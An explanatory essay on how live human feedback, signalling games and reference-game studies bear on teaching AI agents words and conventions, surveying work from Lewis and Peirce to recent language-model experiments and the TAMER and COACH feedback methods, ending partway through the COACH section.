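# Live human feedback as a way to teach agents language and conventions

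## Why the use of symbols is hard to program

Live human feedback is any reaction a person gives to an artificial agent's behaviour while they work or talk together, such as a button press, a correction, a follow-up message, or the person's next action. An agent here is a program that acts or speaks in response to what it observes, for example by moving a robot arm or a figure in a virtual room, or by writing in a chat window. Researchers use this feedback to train agents to follow instructions and hold conversations. Some also hope to use it to teach agents words and other conventions, because a word's meaning depends on how a group of people happen to use it, and programmers have found that very hard to write down as a rule.

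*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you". It would be hard to program a rule that checks whether an agent had done this. The rule might require the cup to stand still within half a metre of the person who asked, but a cup on the floor behind their chair would pass, and so would one balanced on their open laptop. At a crowded dinner table, the nearest free spot may be seventy centimetres away, and everyone present would call it near. The programmer can patch each case, but the program must also ignore the cup's colour and recognise the request when someone makes it by saying "could you pop my tea down here" or by patting the table.

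For an earlier DeepMind paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), pairs of people played in a virtual room full of toys, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The researchers supplied 24 basic prompts, such as asking the other player to lift something, and up to ten modifiers, from which the players made 320,144 different instructions. One player, apparently thinking of a red toy aeroplane, asked for "the object next to the magenta table". The partner lifted a blue keyboard beside the same table, and the researchers counted the task as done, although a rule that required lifting the aeroplane would have marked it as a failure.

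Programmers want a rule of this kind because reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, needs a way to score each attempt. The agent's *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action or word in a situation. When the agent acts, it receives a number called a *reward*, and training shifts the policy towards whatever brings more reward. A computer calculates a *scripted reward* using a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. This works well in chess, where the rules of the game settle who won. According to *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), scripting a reward for instructions in ordinary language requires a programming expert, detailed access to the state of the environment, and hard choices about how language should map onto the world.

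Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, uses no reward and instead trains the policy to copy recordings of people doing the task. The recordings form a *fixed dataset*, which is collected before training and does not change in response to what the agent does. Researchers can also have people supply a reward. People judge samples of behaviour, a second network called the *reward model* learns to predict how they would judge new behaviour, and the agent trains on its predictions. The samples may be *on-policy data*, which come from the same version of the agent that is in training, or they may be older. Training still requires *credit assignment*, which means working out which of the agent's many actions or words a judgement was about.

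*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains why imitation usually comes before learning from feedback. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand of them before seeing anything to approve. The person's verdicts also teach the agent little in the meantime, because the information a verdict Y gives about the behaviour B can't exceed the verdict's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is (I(B;Y) ≤ H(Y)). A yes-or-no verdict can carry one bit if the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In addition, how far a learner falls short of an expert depends on what the learner would do in the situations that experts tend to reach. A beginner hardly ever reaches those situations, so people rarely get to comment on its behaviour there.

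### Signs, conventions and physical symbols

Better engineering might solve some of these problems, but the problem with "near" and "cup" is more fundamental because it comes from the kind of sign a word is. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by how they are connected to the things they stand for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives his examples. An *icon* shares some quality with its object, as a portrait does with the sitter. An *index* has a factual, often causal, connection with its object. A weathercock turns with the wind, and molehills show that there are moles. A *symbol* has only a general or conventional connection. "Man" and "homme" refer to the same thing, but neither word looks like a man or is caused by a man's presence.

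Peirce also held that a sign and its object need an *interpretant*, roughly the understanding that the sign produces, because a sign signifies only when it is interpreted. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how robots might acquire language, concludes from this that the tie between a sign and its object varies with context, community and generation.

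Real signs mix Peirce's types. The "you" in the cup request works by convention, but a listener must also notice who is talking to whom. In *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025) argue that human interaction contains no pure icons or indices. Their claim is a problem for theories in which children master icons and indices first and then build symbols on them. It is less of a problem for the idea that words depend on the practice of their users, since Gregoromichelaki and Mills also describe linguistic forms as constantly under revision, sometimes within a single conversation.

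Users of a language cannot have first come to share a practice by agreeing on it, because they would have needed a language to make the agreement. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), looked for another explanation in *coordination problems*, where several people each do best by fitting their choice to what the others will do. Suppose two friends are cut off during a phone call. If both ring back, both get the busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. Or suppose they want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. Each gains 1 if they pick the same one and 0 if they don't, so there are two equally good solutions, and nothing about the restaurants favours either.

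A convention, for Lewis, is an arbitrary solution to a problem of this sort that keeps itself going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces the full definition. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in a situation that keeps coming up, is a convention when:

1. all members of the population follow R;
2. each of them expects the others to follow it too;
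3. their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that all but at most one do;
5. there is another regularity R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would want everyone to follow on the same proviso.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause makes the convention arbitrary. English speakers could have called a cup a "wolf", and each of them would then have good reason to keep doing so.

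A convention is a shared, arbitrary way of using a sign that people keep following because each expects the others to. A symbol is anything that stands for something because its users agree that it does. This agreement need not be explicit; their habits and expectations only have to match.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of the definition, and two of their objections matter for machines. Margaret Gilbert and others object that Lewis leaves out the fact that people ought to follow conventions and tend to be reproached for breaking them. Lewis thought the reproach would follow from everyone's interests, while Gilbert thinks it is part of the concept of a convention. On either view, a learner who misuses a word will get a puzzled look or a correction, which is live feedback. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible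 language. Their words are still conventional, so a speaker can evidently take part in a convention without the sophisticated beliefs Lewis requires.

Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson deny that convention helps explain language. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy, but it argues that a single person can have conventions by coordinating with their own past and future selves. Even if that is right, the conventions of a spoken language plainly need more than one person.

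Some conventions also last only a few seconds. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) describes a woman at a conference who sees a colleague arrive, waves, points to her own name badge and gestures through the crowd. The colleague understands that the registration desk is over there. In an empty room, with the desk in plain view, the same gesture would look like a rather officious order to go and register. Chater argues that people reach such momentary agreements too often and too fast to discuss them, so they must silently work out what the other person would accept. These agreements are hard to program because, unlike words, they aren't listed in any dictionary.

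AI has its own older sense of "symbol", which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, explained in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They describe a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as part of a larger expression, inside a machine that creates, modifies, copies and destroys expressions. *Designation* distinguishes a symbol from a mere pattern. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, an address in a computer's memory designates a list because the machine can use the address to fetch and change the list. Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They offered this as an empirical claim that "could indeed be false".

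Newell and Simon's symbols have referents. Their phrase "meaningless tokens" describes the game of formal logic, an earlier stage in their history of the idea. They differ from Lewis on what links a symbol to its referent. In their machine, the link holds because the machine can use the symbol to reach the referent, and it would hold even if there were no other machines or people. For Lewis, a word keeps its meaning only as long as a population keeps using it that way.

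### Symbol use as something a system does

In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind argue that a symbol gets its meaning from a convention, and is a symbol only for those who take part in that convention. The 7 on a pocket calculator is therefore a symbol for the person who reads it, but not for the calculator, which takes no part in the convention and could not adapt if people began to write 7 for eight. A system takes part in a convention through its dealings with others, which observers can see. The evidence for symbol use is therefore in the system's behaviour, whatever the mechanism inside. Researchers can measure that behaviour, so they can try to train it.

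If the argument has a weak point, it is treating participation in a convention as a matter of behavior. Lewis's definition mentions expectations and preferences, and a system might conform outwardly without having any. But Santoro and colleagues require more than conformity. Their participant must be able to pick up, use, change and create conventions of meaning with others, which can be called *symbolic competence*. A parrot conforms to a few English conventions but lacks most of these abilities.

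They divide symbolic behaviour into six traits, which can be illustrated with a household that has a robot. The behaviour is *receptive*, meaning that participants can take up a convention that others already have. Someone says "we call this counter the pass", and from then on the robot brings the plates there when asked to bring them to the pass. It is *constructive* because participants make new conventions when they need them. Two people who keep mixing up two grey mugs start calling the chipped one "Tuesday", and a robot with this trait could have proposed the name. It is *embedded* because a symbol gets part of its meaning from other symbols. What counts as a "cup" in this kitchen depends on whether the family also says "mug" and "beaker".

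Symbolic behaviour is *malleable* when it can adapt a convention to suit the occasion. During a game on the kitchen table, everyone treats an upturned cup as the goalkeeper, and after the game it is a cup again. Behaviour is *meaningful* when it is guided by what the symbols are about and why people use them, as well as by their form. A robot that understands the purpose of the cup request will leave the cup within reach, with the handle turned the right way. Symbolic behaviour is also *graded*, meaning that it comes in degrees. A toddler can recite "one, two, three" long before being able to fetch three spoons.

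Because of the last trait, the question about machines is how much of the ability they have and in which respects, not simply whether they have it. Santoro and colleagues judged that machines had yet to replicate the human ability in full. They last revised the paper in January 2022, so their comments on language models describe systems from before ChatGPT. Chater, still working mainly from the 2020 model GPT-3, reported that it had answered "one" when asked how many eyes the sun has. Later models handle such questions easily, and they will use a made-up word correctly after a single definition, which is the receptive trait in its simplest form. Better answers to trick questions do not settle Chater's deeper complaint, which is that language models are not trying to communicate at all.

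### Two readings of one phrase

If symbolic competence is a matter of behaviour among people, the training signal has to come from people too. Santoro and colleagues proposed combining large datasets of human behaviour with feedback from humans who interact with the agent. They wrote that such interaction offers signals that "cannot be programmed a priori", meaning before the agent interacts with anyone. This phrase supports two claims, one much stronger than the other.

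On the weak reading, the claim is that nobody can write the reward by hand. The cup request is a good argument for this. In the DeepMind study that the cup example comes from, agents trained on scripted rewards also did well on scripted tests but struggled with real people. *Text2Reward* (2023) is a partial exception, because it has a language model write the reward code from a plain description of the task. But descriptions leave out details. A robot told to open a cabinet may pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge can damage the cabinet. So after every training cycle, the system shows users videos of the robot at work and asks what to improve, and their comments go into the next version of the code. The language model's information about cabinets also came from human writing. The weak reading therefore needs only a slight change, because people still supply what goes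 into the reward even when a machine writes it.

The strong reading, that an agent cannot acquire symbolic competence without live feedback, does not follow from the weak reading. Recorded conversations are also full of signals that no programmer wrote, so the fact that a signal cannot be programmed is no reason to prefer live reactions to recordings. The strong reading also requires that people's live reactions contain something that recordings of other people lack. Chater's momentary bargains may be an example, since no recording can include a convention that two partners have yet to invent. Experiments can test whether agents miss anything without live reactions by comparing live reactions with fixed datasets and simulated partners.

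Santoro and colleagues did not commit to the strong reading, since they also recommended datasets. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* had gone a little further, saying that agents would ideally be trained while they interact with humans. The DeepMind team considered this impractical for the time being and used recordings instead.

### The reply from built-in machinery

Those who would rather build symbolic machinery into the agent can accept much of this. They may say that a test of behaviour shows that a system uses symbols but not how, so a mechanism is still needed. Newell and Simon predicted that anyone who takes a generally intelligent system apart will find that it is a physical symbol system. Examining the inside of an agent that displayed all six traits would be a good test of this prediction. Taniguchi and colleagues, who do not favour the symbolic approach, report that its main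 attraction is the freedom to manipulate symbols regardless of the material that carries them. A program with an explicit rule for "put X next to Y" applies it to any X and Y it can identify, including pairs it has never met, whereas a network that learns from examples may not generalise that far.

In 1976, Newell and Simon counted it as evidence for their hypothesis that no rival theory was specific enough to show how intelligent behaviour could come about. That part of their case no longer holds, because neural networks are now a fully specified rival, and they produce fluent language without a designer having built in symbols of the Newell and Simon kind. This counts against the need for a designer to install symbols, but a network might still develop something like them during training, and only analysis of its inner workings could show whether it has. Taniguchi and colleagues were therefore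 too quick to call the hypothesis "simply wrong" in 2018, on the ground that the brain more likely works with continuous and distributed patterns.

Even if the case for built-in machinery were entirely right, the cup problem would remain. Newell and Simon's own first requirement is that a symbol can designate any expression, with the choice not fixed in advance. The machinery can store the fact that "Tuesday" is the chipped mug, combine it with other facts and act on it, but it has to get that fact from the people in the kitchen, just as a neural network would.

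## How two partners settle on a shared meaning

Lewis also described a game in which two players who share no language could develop one. The *sender* sees something the *receiver* cannot, and sends a signal about it. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both players win if the action suits what the sender saw, and otherwise both get nothing. The signals mean nothing at the start. Suppose a waiter takes orders for tea or coffee, each equally likely, and can only hold up a red card or a blue card to the cook. Red for tea and blue for coffee would be a perfect code, and so would the reverse, but the waiter and the cook cannot discuss which to use.

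In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved that a very simple learning rule leads the waiter and the cook to agree on what each card means, without either needing any idea of what the other is thinking. The waiter has one urn for tea orders and one for coffee orders, each starting with a red ball and a blue ball. When a guest orders tea, the waiter draws a ball from the tea urn, shows the cook the card of that colour and puts the ball back. The cook has one urn for each card, each starting with a ball marked "tea" and a ball marked "coffee". The cook draws from the urn that matches the card and makes the drink marked on the ball. If the guest gets the right drink, both players add another ball of the kind they drew to the urn it came from. If the drink is wrong, the urns stay as they are.

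At the start, both outcomes of every draw are equally likely, so the guest gets the right drink with probability 0.500. If the first success comes from a tea order and a red card, the waiter's tea urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the cook's red urn holds two tea balls and one coffee. The next tea order succeeds with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.611. A coffee order now succeeds with probability only 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 0.417, because the cook is more likely to choose tea on seeing red. The average of the two probabilities is 37/72, or about 0.514.

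There is a general formula. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of red and blue balls in the waiter's tea urn, and *c* and *d* the numbers of red and blue balls in the coffee urn. The cook's urns always hold matching numbers, because both players add a ball at the same time. The chance of success is then

1/2 + (ad − bc)² / (2(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

This can't fall below one half, and it equals one half only when ad = bc, meaning the waiter is as likely to show red for tea as for coffee. The table gives the chance of success after each possible second success, assuming the first was tea with a red card.

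| Second success | Share of second successes | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, red card | 43% | 0.531 |
| Coffee, blue card | 24% | 0.556 |
| Tea, blue card | 16% | 0.500 |
| Coffee, red card | 16% | 0.500 |

So roughly two in three of these second successes strengthen the emerging code, and the others undo the gain. Over many rounds, this bias leads the pair to a perfect code. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100%, and that each of the two perfect codes is equally likely to emerge. They showed that the proportions of balls stop changing on average only at the two perfect codes and at the useless mixtures where ad = bc. These mixtures are unstable, so any chance imbalance tends to grow, and the random draws keep creating imbalances. The hardest step was to show that the process cannot get stuck where one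 card or one drink has all but vanished from the urns. The theorem describes only the long run and doesn't give a number of rounds after which the waiter and cook will understand each other.

### Codes that get stuck

With three drinks and three cards, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the waiter has come to show red for both tea and coffee, and either blue or green for water. The cook makes tea or coffee on seeing red, and pours water on seeing blue or green. Guests who order water always get it, while guests who order tea or coffee get the right drink half the time, so two rounds in three succeed. Blue alone would be enough for water, but if the waiter tries green for tea, the cook pours water and nobody adds a ball.

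Argiento and colleagues had seen outcomes of this sort in simulations, but could not tell whether they would last. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, showed that they can, for any number of states and signals. The chance of success still rises on average from one round to the next, so it always converges. But there is a positive probability that learning converges to an imperfect code, in which some states have several signals and some signals stand for several states. The theorem does not give the size of that probability. Hu and colleagues point out that most ordinary languages have the same flaws.

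Communication can also fail with two drinks if one is much more popular. If nine guests in ten order tea, a cook who ignores the cards and always makes tea will be right 90% of the time. Argiento and colleagues found in simulations that urn learners can settle into this habit. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, report a proof of the corresponding result for large evolving populations, where more successful strategies spread. They call the case of two equally likely states "very special". In some versions of the evolutionary model, adding random mutation can prevent this failure, depending on how often senders and receivers mutate.

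Rewarding success can therefore create a convention even if neither player has the expectations and common knowledge that Lewis's definition requires. How well the convention works depends partly on luck.

### Joining a code that already exists

An agent that learns from people is usually in a different position, because the people already have a language. Suppose the cook always makes tea for red and coffee for blue, so only the waiter is learning. The first guest still has an even chance of getting the right drink. After one success with tea, the waiter's tea urn holds two red balls and one blue. The chance of success on the next round is then 2/3 for a tea order and still 1/2 for a coffee order. The average is 7/12, or about 0.583, compared with 0.514 when both were learning.

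A blue card never succeeds for tea, so the tea urn never gains a second blue ball. After ten successful tea orders, the waiter shows red for tea with probability 11/12, and no later success can lower that probability. Adding more drinks doesn't stall learning either, provided the cook has a separate card for each one, though an unpopular drink takes longer to learn. The waiter also doesn't influence which code the two settle on. Red always ends up meaning tea here, whereas it does so only half the time when both partners are learning.

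In terms of the six traits of symbolic behaviour, two learners starting from nothing are constructive, since they make a convention, while a waiter with an experienced cook is receptive. Argiento and colleagues say a similar arrangement seems likely in real life, with the sender picking a code and keeping to it while the receiver gradually conforms. Learning from a fixed partner is easier, but the partner's presence matters less, because a written list of the drinks the cook makes for each card would teach the waiter the same code.

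People adjust to whoever they are talking to more than this cook does. That makes it easier to succeed with one partner, but it can get in the way of a common language. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* shows how this happens in groups of neural networks that develop their own signals.

In this 2026 study, half the agents in some groups always spoke and the other half always listened. These groups succeeded at the task without arriving at a single language, because the listeners learned to understand each speaker separately. Groups whose members alternated roles converged on a shared language and needed far less practice. On photographs of faces, ten such agents reached 95% success after about 500,000 interactions, compared with about 20 million for ten agents with fixed roles. An agent that only listens to people, or only speaks to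 them, may therefore communicate well without a convention that the whole community shares.

### How people shorten their descriptions

The waiter and cook begin with meaningless cards, but most new conventions grow out of a language the partners already speak. Psychologists study this with *reference games*, in which a speaker describes one item from a set and a listener has to pick it out. In a repeated reference game, the same items come up again and again. The items are often *tangrams*, figures made of a few flat geometric shapes, because tangrams have no standard names.

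Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported in 1964 that speakers shorten their descriptions as a game goes on. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied the same process in 1986 as a joint effort in which partners try to reduce their combined work. A speaker might begin with "the one that looks like a dancer leaping to the right with one arm up" and end with "leaping dancer", which works because both partners remember the longer description.

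*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) released a large open corpus of such games, collected over the web. One part contains 7,867 messages from 83 games with 12 tangrams each. According to *TRACE* (2026), which cites an analysis of the corpus by Zhao and Conwell, pairs of people picked the right figure 78% of the time in the first round and 96% in the sixth. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the wording changed, with the meanings of the descriptions becoming stable within each pair but growing further apart between pairs. One pair could call a figure a dancer while another called it a kite, so the descriptions were arbitrary in the way Lewis's fifth clause requires.

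Some psychologists call these phrases *conceptual pacts*, meaning temporary agreements between particular partners, and reserve "convention" for the lasting habits of a community. The pacts still fit the broader definition of a convention, though they involve only two people and may last only half an hour.

It is less clear how much the listener's replies contribute. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that in the first round of the Hawkins corpus, listeners who replied to the speaker chose the wrong figure 20% of the time, and those who chose silently did so 23% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. But listeners decided whether to reply, and they probably asked questions when a description was confusing, so the comparison may understate how much the replies helped.

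Not everyone settles on short phrases. Vaduguru and colleagues ran their own games and classed 9 of 30 human speakers describing photographs, and 6 of 12 describing tangrams, as "low consistency". These speakers kept finding new ways to describe the same picture, and their listeners took longer to respond. Researchers who compare a model with "human" behaviour in these games sometimes mean only the people who converged.

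### Models that follow but do not lead

An early system from Robert Hawkins, Minae Kwon and colleagues (2020) learned from a partner during the game. According to *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), people typed descriptions of photographs, the model chose one of four, and feedback on the choice followed. The system adapted to its partner over the rounds by updating its *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Vaduguru and colleagues add that the system used a description's grammar to work out which parts were worth reusing. Of the machine studies, this one comes closest to adding a ball to an urn after each success.

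Large language models can also adapt without changing their weights, because the earlier rounds of a game can stay in their *context*, the text and images they process before each reply. These models also learn from vast amounts of human conversation, in which people often shorten their phrases, so one might expect the models to shorten theirs too.

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models that handle both text and images, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. They used recordings of 54 games between people. Each game had four similar photographs, and each photograph came up six times. When a model was the listener, it received the messages the human speaker had typed, which got shorter towards the end.

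The models could follow this shorthand, at least when the game was easy to track. When the photographs appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% accuracy by the end, compared with 99.5% for people. The history evidently helped, because when GPT-4 saw each message without the earlier rounds, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the messages got shorter. But in this easy version, a model could have succeeded by matching words to a photograph's label without looking at the photograph. When the researchers reshuffled the photographs and their labels on every turn, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 91.2%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

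As speakers, the models did not develop a shorthand of their own. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later rounds, and the two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly explicit instructions. A general request to give only as much information as necessary helped some models a little. When told to keep shortening their messages, the three stronger models did so, but they kept switching to new words, so the listener had to work out each message afresh. They behaved more like people only when Hua and Artzi more or less dictated the behaviour, by also telling them to reuse words from earlier messages and to keep a phrase once it could not get any shorter.

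Their explanation is that talking takes a model no effort. A person who has to type "the one that looks like a dancer leaping to the right" six times has a good reason to look for something shorter, but a language model has no such incentive unless its training provides one.

### Training on other people's shorthand

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) supplied the missing training with examples from television scripts. A program searched 2,000 scripts for places where a character mentions something at length and later mentions it again more briefly. The researchers turned these into *preference pairs*, each containing two possible continuations of the same conversation, one marked as better. Training makes the better continuation more probable and the other less probable.

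About 11,000 pairs favoured the short phrase for a later mention. About 10,000 others favoured the long phrase for a first mention, because a model that learned only to be brief might say "the dancer" before its partner knew which figure it meant. The researchers also taught the models to write a special marker before each repeated mention, which helped them treat first and later mentions differently.

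Retrained versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama played a reference game without pictures, in which the speaker describes an everyday object without using its name. Over six rounds, Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and Llama shortened its messages by 14%. The original models tended to write longer messages as the game went on. The retrained models' wording also became more stable, and the listener, another language model, became more accurate. Retraining only slightly changed scores on a broad test of general ability, with Gemma gaining 0.2 points and Llama losing 0.8.

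People still did much better, finishing at 17.3 characters, though that figure favors them because it leaves out the 35.5% of human speakers whose wording stayed inconsistent. Hua and colleagues think many of these speakers misread the instructions and believed they had to change their descriptions each time. Still, it is striking that a model can learn to form conventions with a new partner from conversations between fictional characters.

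### Rewarding short messages that work

Vaduguru and colleagues had one model describe pictures to another and rewarded descriptions that were both short and successful. They used no examples of people shortening their phrases. Both models were versions of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. Each simulated game had 20 turns and used four pictures, each of which came up five times.

On each turn, the speaker model produced four candidate descriptions of the target, and the listener model guessed a picture for each one. The researchers took the shortest description that led to a correct guess and paired it, as the better description, with every candidate that was longer or had led to a wrong guess. Suppose the candidates have nine, seven, six and two words, and the listener guesses correctly only from the nine-word and six-word ones. The six-word description then counts as better than the other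 three, including the two-word one, which is shorter but leads to a wrong guess. The program then added one of the four candidates, picked at random, to the game's history.

The speaker gets briefer over the game, although nothing in this procedure compares a description with earlier descriptions of the same picture or requires the speaker to shorten them. This is probably because the listener can see the history too. In the first round, "red kite" may leave the listener guessing between two photographs. Once the listener has seen which photograph the speaker meant by a fuller description containing those words, "red kite" may be enough. The shortest description that works therefore tends to get shorter from round to round, and so do the descriptions in the training pairs.

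The researchers trained the speaker on pairs from 500 simulated games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, then tested it with people. Each person played two games as the listener, one with this speaker and one with a speaker without the same training. After excluding incomplete games, the researchers had 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams.

On photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over the course of a game, while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. On tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The speaker kept reusing its earlier words and tended to drop small words such as "the" and "with" first, as people do. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded 52% faster to its messages about photographs and 35% faster to those about tangrams. On the last repetition, they also answered this speaker faster than they answered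 the comparison speakers. They may not have noticed the difference, since they showed no clear preference when asked to compare the two speakers on photographs.

Both parts of the reward were necessary. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over a game with photographs, and it repeated whole messages when a word or two would have been enough. A speaker trained on brevity alone wrote short messages that another model, GPT-5-mini, could barely use. On photographs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy as the listener fell almost to chance. The researchers did not test the brevity-only speaker with people, but people probably wouldn't have done much better. The waiter and cook needed only a reward for success because holding up a red card takes no more effort than holding up a blue one.

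Vaduguru and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no additional data from people. This is true of the simulated games, but people wrote the captions used to train the listener model, and the tangram models also learned from people's descriptions in one-off games. The training included no live human partner and no records of people playing repeatedly with the same partner, yet the speaker still offered people phrases they could pick up during a game. This bears on the claim that conventions have to be learned from live feedback.

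### Tests of newer models

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models had picked up this ability without special training. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 play a tangram game with people and with copies of itself. The partners alternated as speaker and listener for 50 turns, and each of ten figures came up five times.

Pairs of people became more accurate and used fewer words, as usual, going from 81% accuracy to 93% and from 20 words per message to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies started at 56% accuracy and reached 99% by the fourth round, but their messages only shortened from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs of one person and GPT-5 were the least accurate, starting at 54% and reaching only about 70% by the last round, when they still used about 30 words per message. In some of the mixed games, the person proposed a short name for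 a figure and GPT-5 did not adopt it.

One possible explanation is style, since people mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its messages as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and accuracy in the mixed pairs improved somewhat but remained well below that of human pairs. Partners of this version thought it was human 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the ordinary version, so people evidently can't be relied on to notice when a partner doesn't share their conventions.

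Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of GPT-5 see the figures in similar ways, and so do two people. On this view, the ability to form a convention belongs to the pair rather than to either partner.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the GPT-5 copies were forming conventions. Two copies of a model may use the same words because they would describe the figure that way to anyone. To check this, the researchers compared real pairs with artificial pairs, which combined players from two different games at points where both were describing the same figure. The players in an artificial pair had experience with the figure but not with each other. Real human partners shared more wording than artificial human pairs, and the gap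 grew over time. For GPT-5, the overlap was nearly complete for both real and artificial pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The GPT-5 pairs in this study succeeded in 95% of rounds. They used about 129 words per round, against about 21 for people, so each description could usually be understood on its own. Their games were also much shorter, averaging 20 rounds against 78 for people, which gave them less opportunity to develop a shorthand. The result does not fully explain what Jones and colleagues saw. If the GPT-5 pairs in their study had merely been describing figures as they would to anyone, accuracy should not have jumped from 56% to 99%, so those pairs must have learned something from the earlier rounds. An artificial-pair test on their games could show whether what they learned was specific to the partner.

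The most natural of these games gave the least encouraging results. Zeng and colleagues let partners chat freely while they matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds, with fixed roles. The model was GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off to keep the conversation moving. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points per round for pairs of people, but fell by 5.3 points for pairs of models and by 15.3 points when the model described the baskets to a person. In those mixed games, the model shortened its descriptions about as quickly as human speakers did, but it reused fewer of its earlier words as the rounds went on. It followed its instructions to be concise without making sure that its partner could still understand it, much like the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues had trained on brevity alone.

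GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these tests, and it might have done better with its reasoning turned on. The much smaller Gemma speaker did surprisingly well with people. Its training rewarded it for being understood, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had only instructions about how to talk, and this difference may fully explain the result. But the Gemma speaker also had an easier task, with four pictures where GPT-5 had ten and GPT-5.2 had twelve. It never had to listen, so it never had to accept a name that a person came up with. A game in which the trained speaker and a person take turns naming things would show whether it can adopt a person's convention as well as start one.

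## Learning from button presses during a shared task

Most of the models in those reference games had finished training before they played with people. An agent can also learn from people while it works with them. A simple way to do this is to give each person two buttons, one for approval and one for disapproval. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, but a press is hard to interpret because it comes a moment late and without an explanation, and it may refer to one step or to everything the agent has done so far.

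### Two ways to read a press

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method that treats a button press as the trainer's judgment of how good an action is in a given situation. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts what the trainer would press after action a in situation s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Most reinforcement learning has to add up rewards that may arrive long after an action, since a good chess move may bring an advantage only twenty moves later. Knox and Stone argued that a TAMER agent can skip this because the trainer considers the consequences before pressing.

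Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines, while the other programs in Knox and Stone's main comparison cleared at most five. Some of those programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the button presses made learning faster but did not produce the best players. *Deep TAMER* (2017) describes a version with a neural network, whose agents played the video game Bowling better than their own trainers after seven minutes of training. People can evidently give useful feedback on play that is better than their own.

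TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. In its first two attempts, it either cut across the green squares, took a safe but slow detour, or took the shortest safe route. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. People's ratings of its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50, averaged +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. On average, people rated the same step positively when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and negatively when it didn't.

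MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, which reads a press as an *advantage*, or how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

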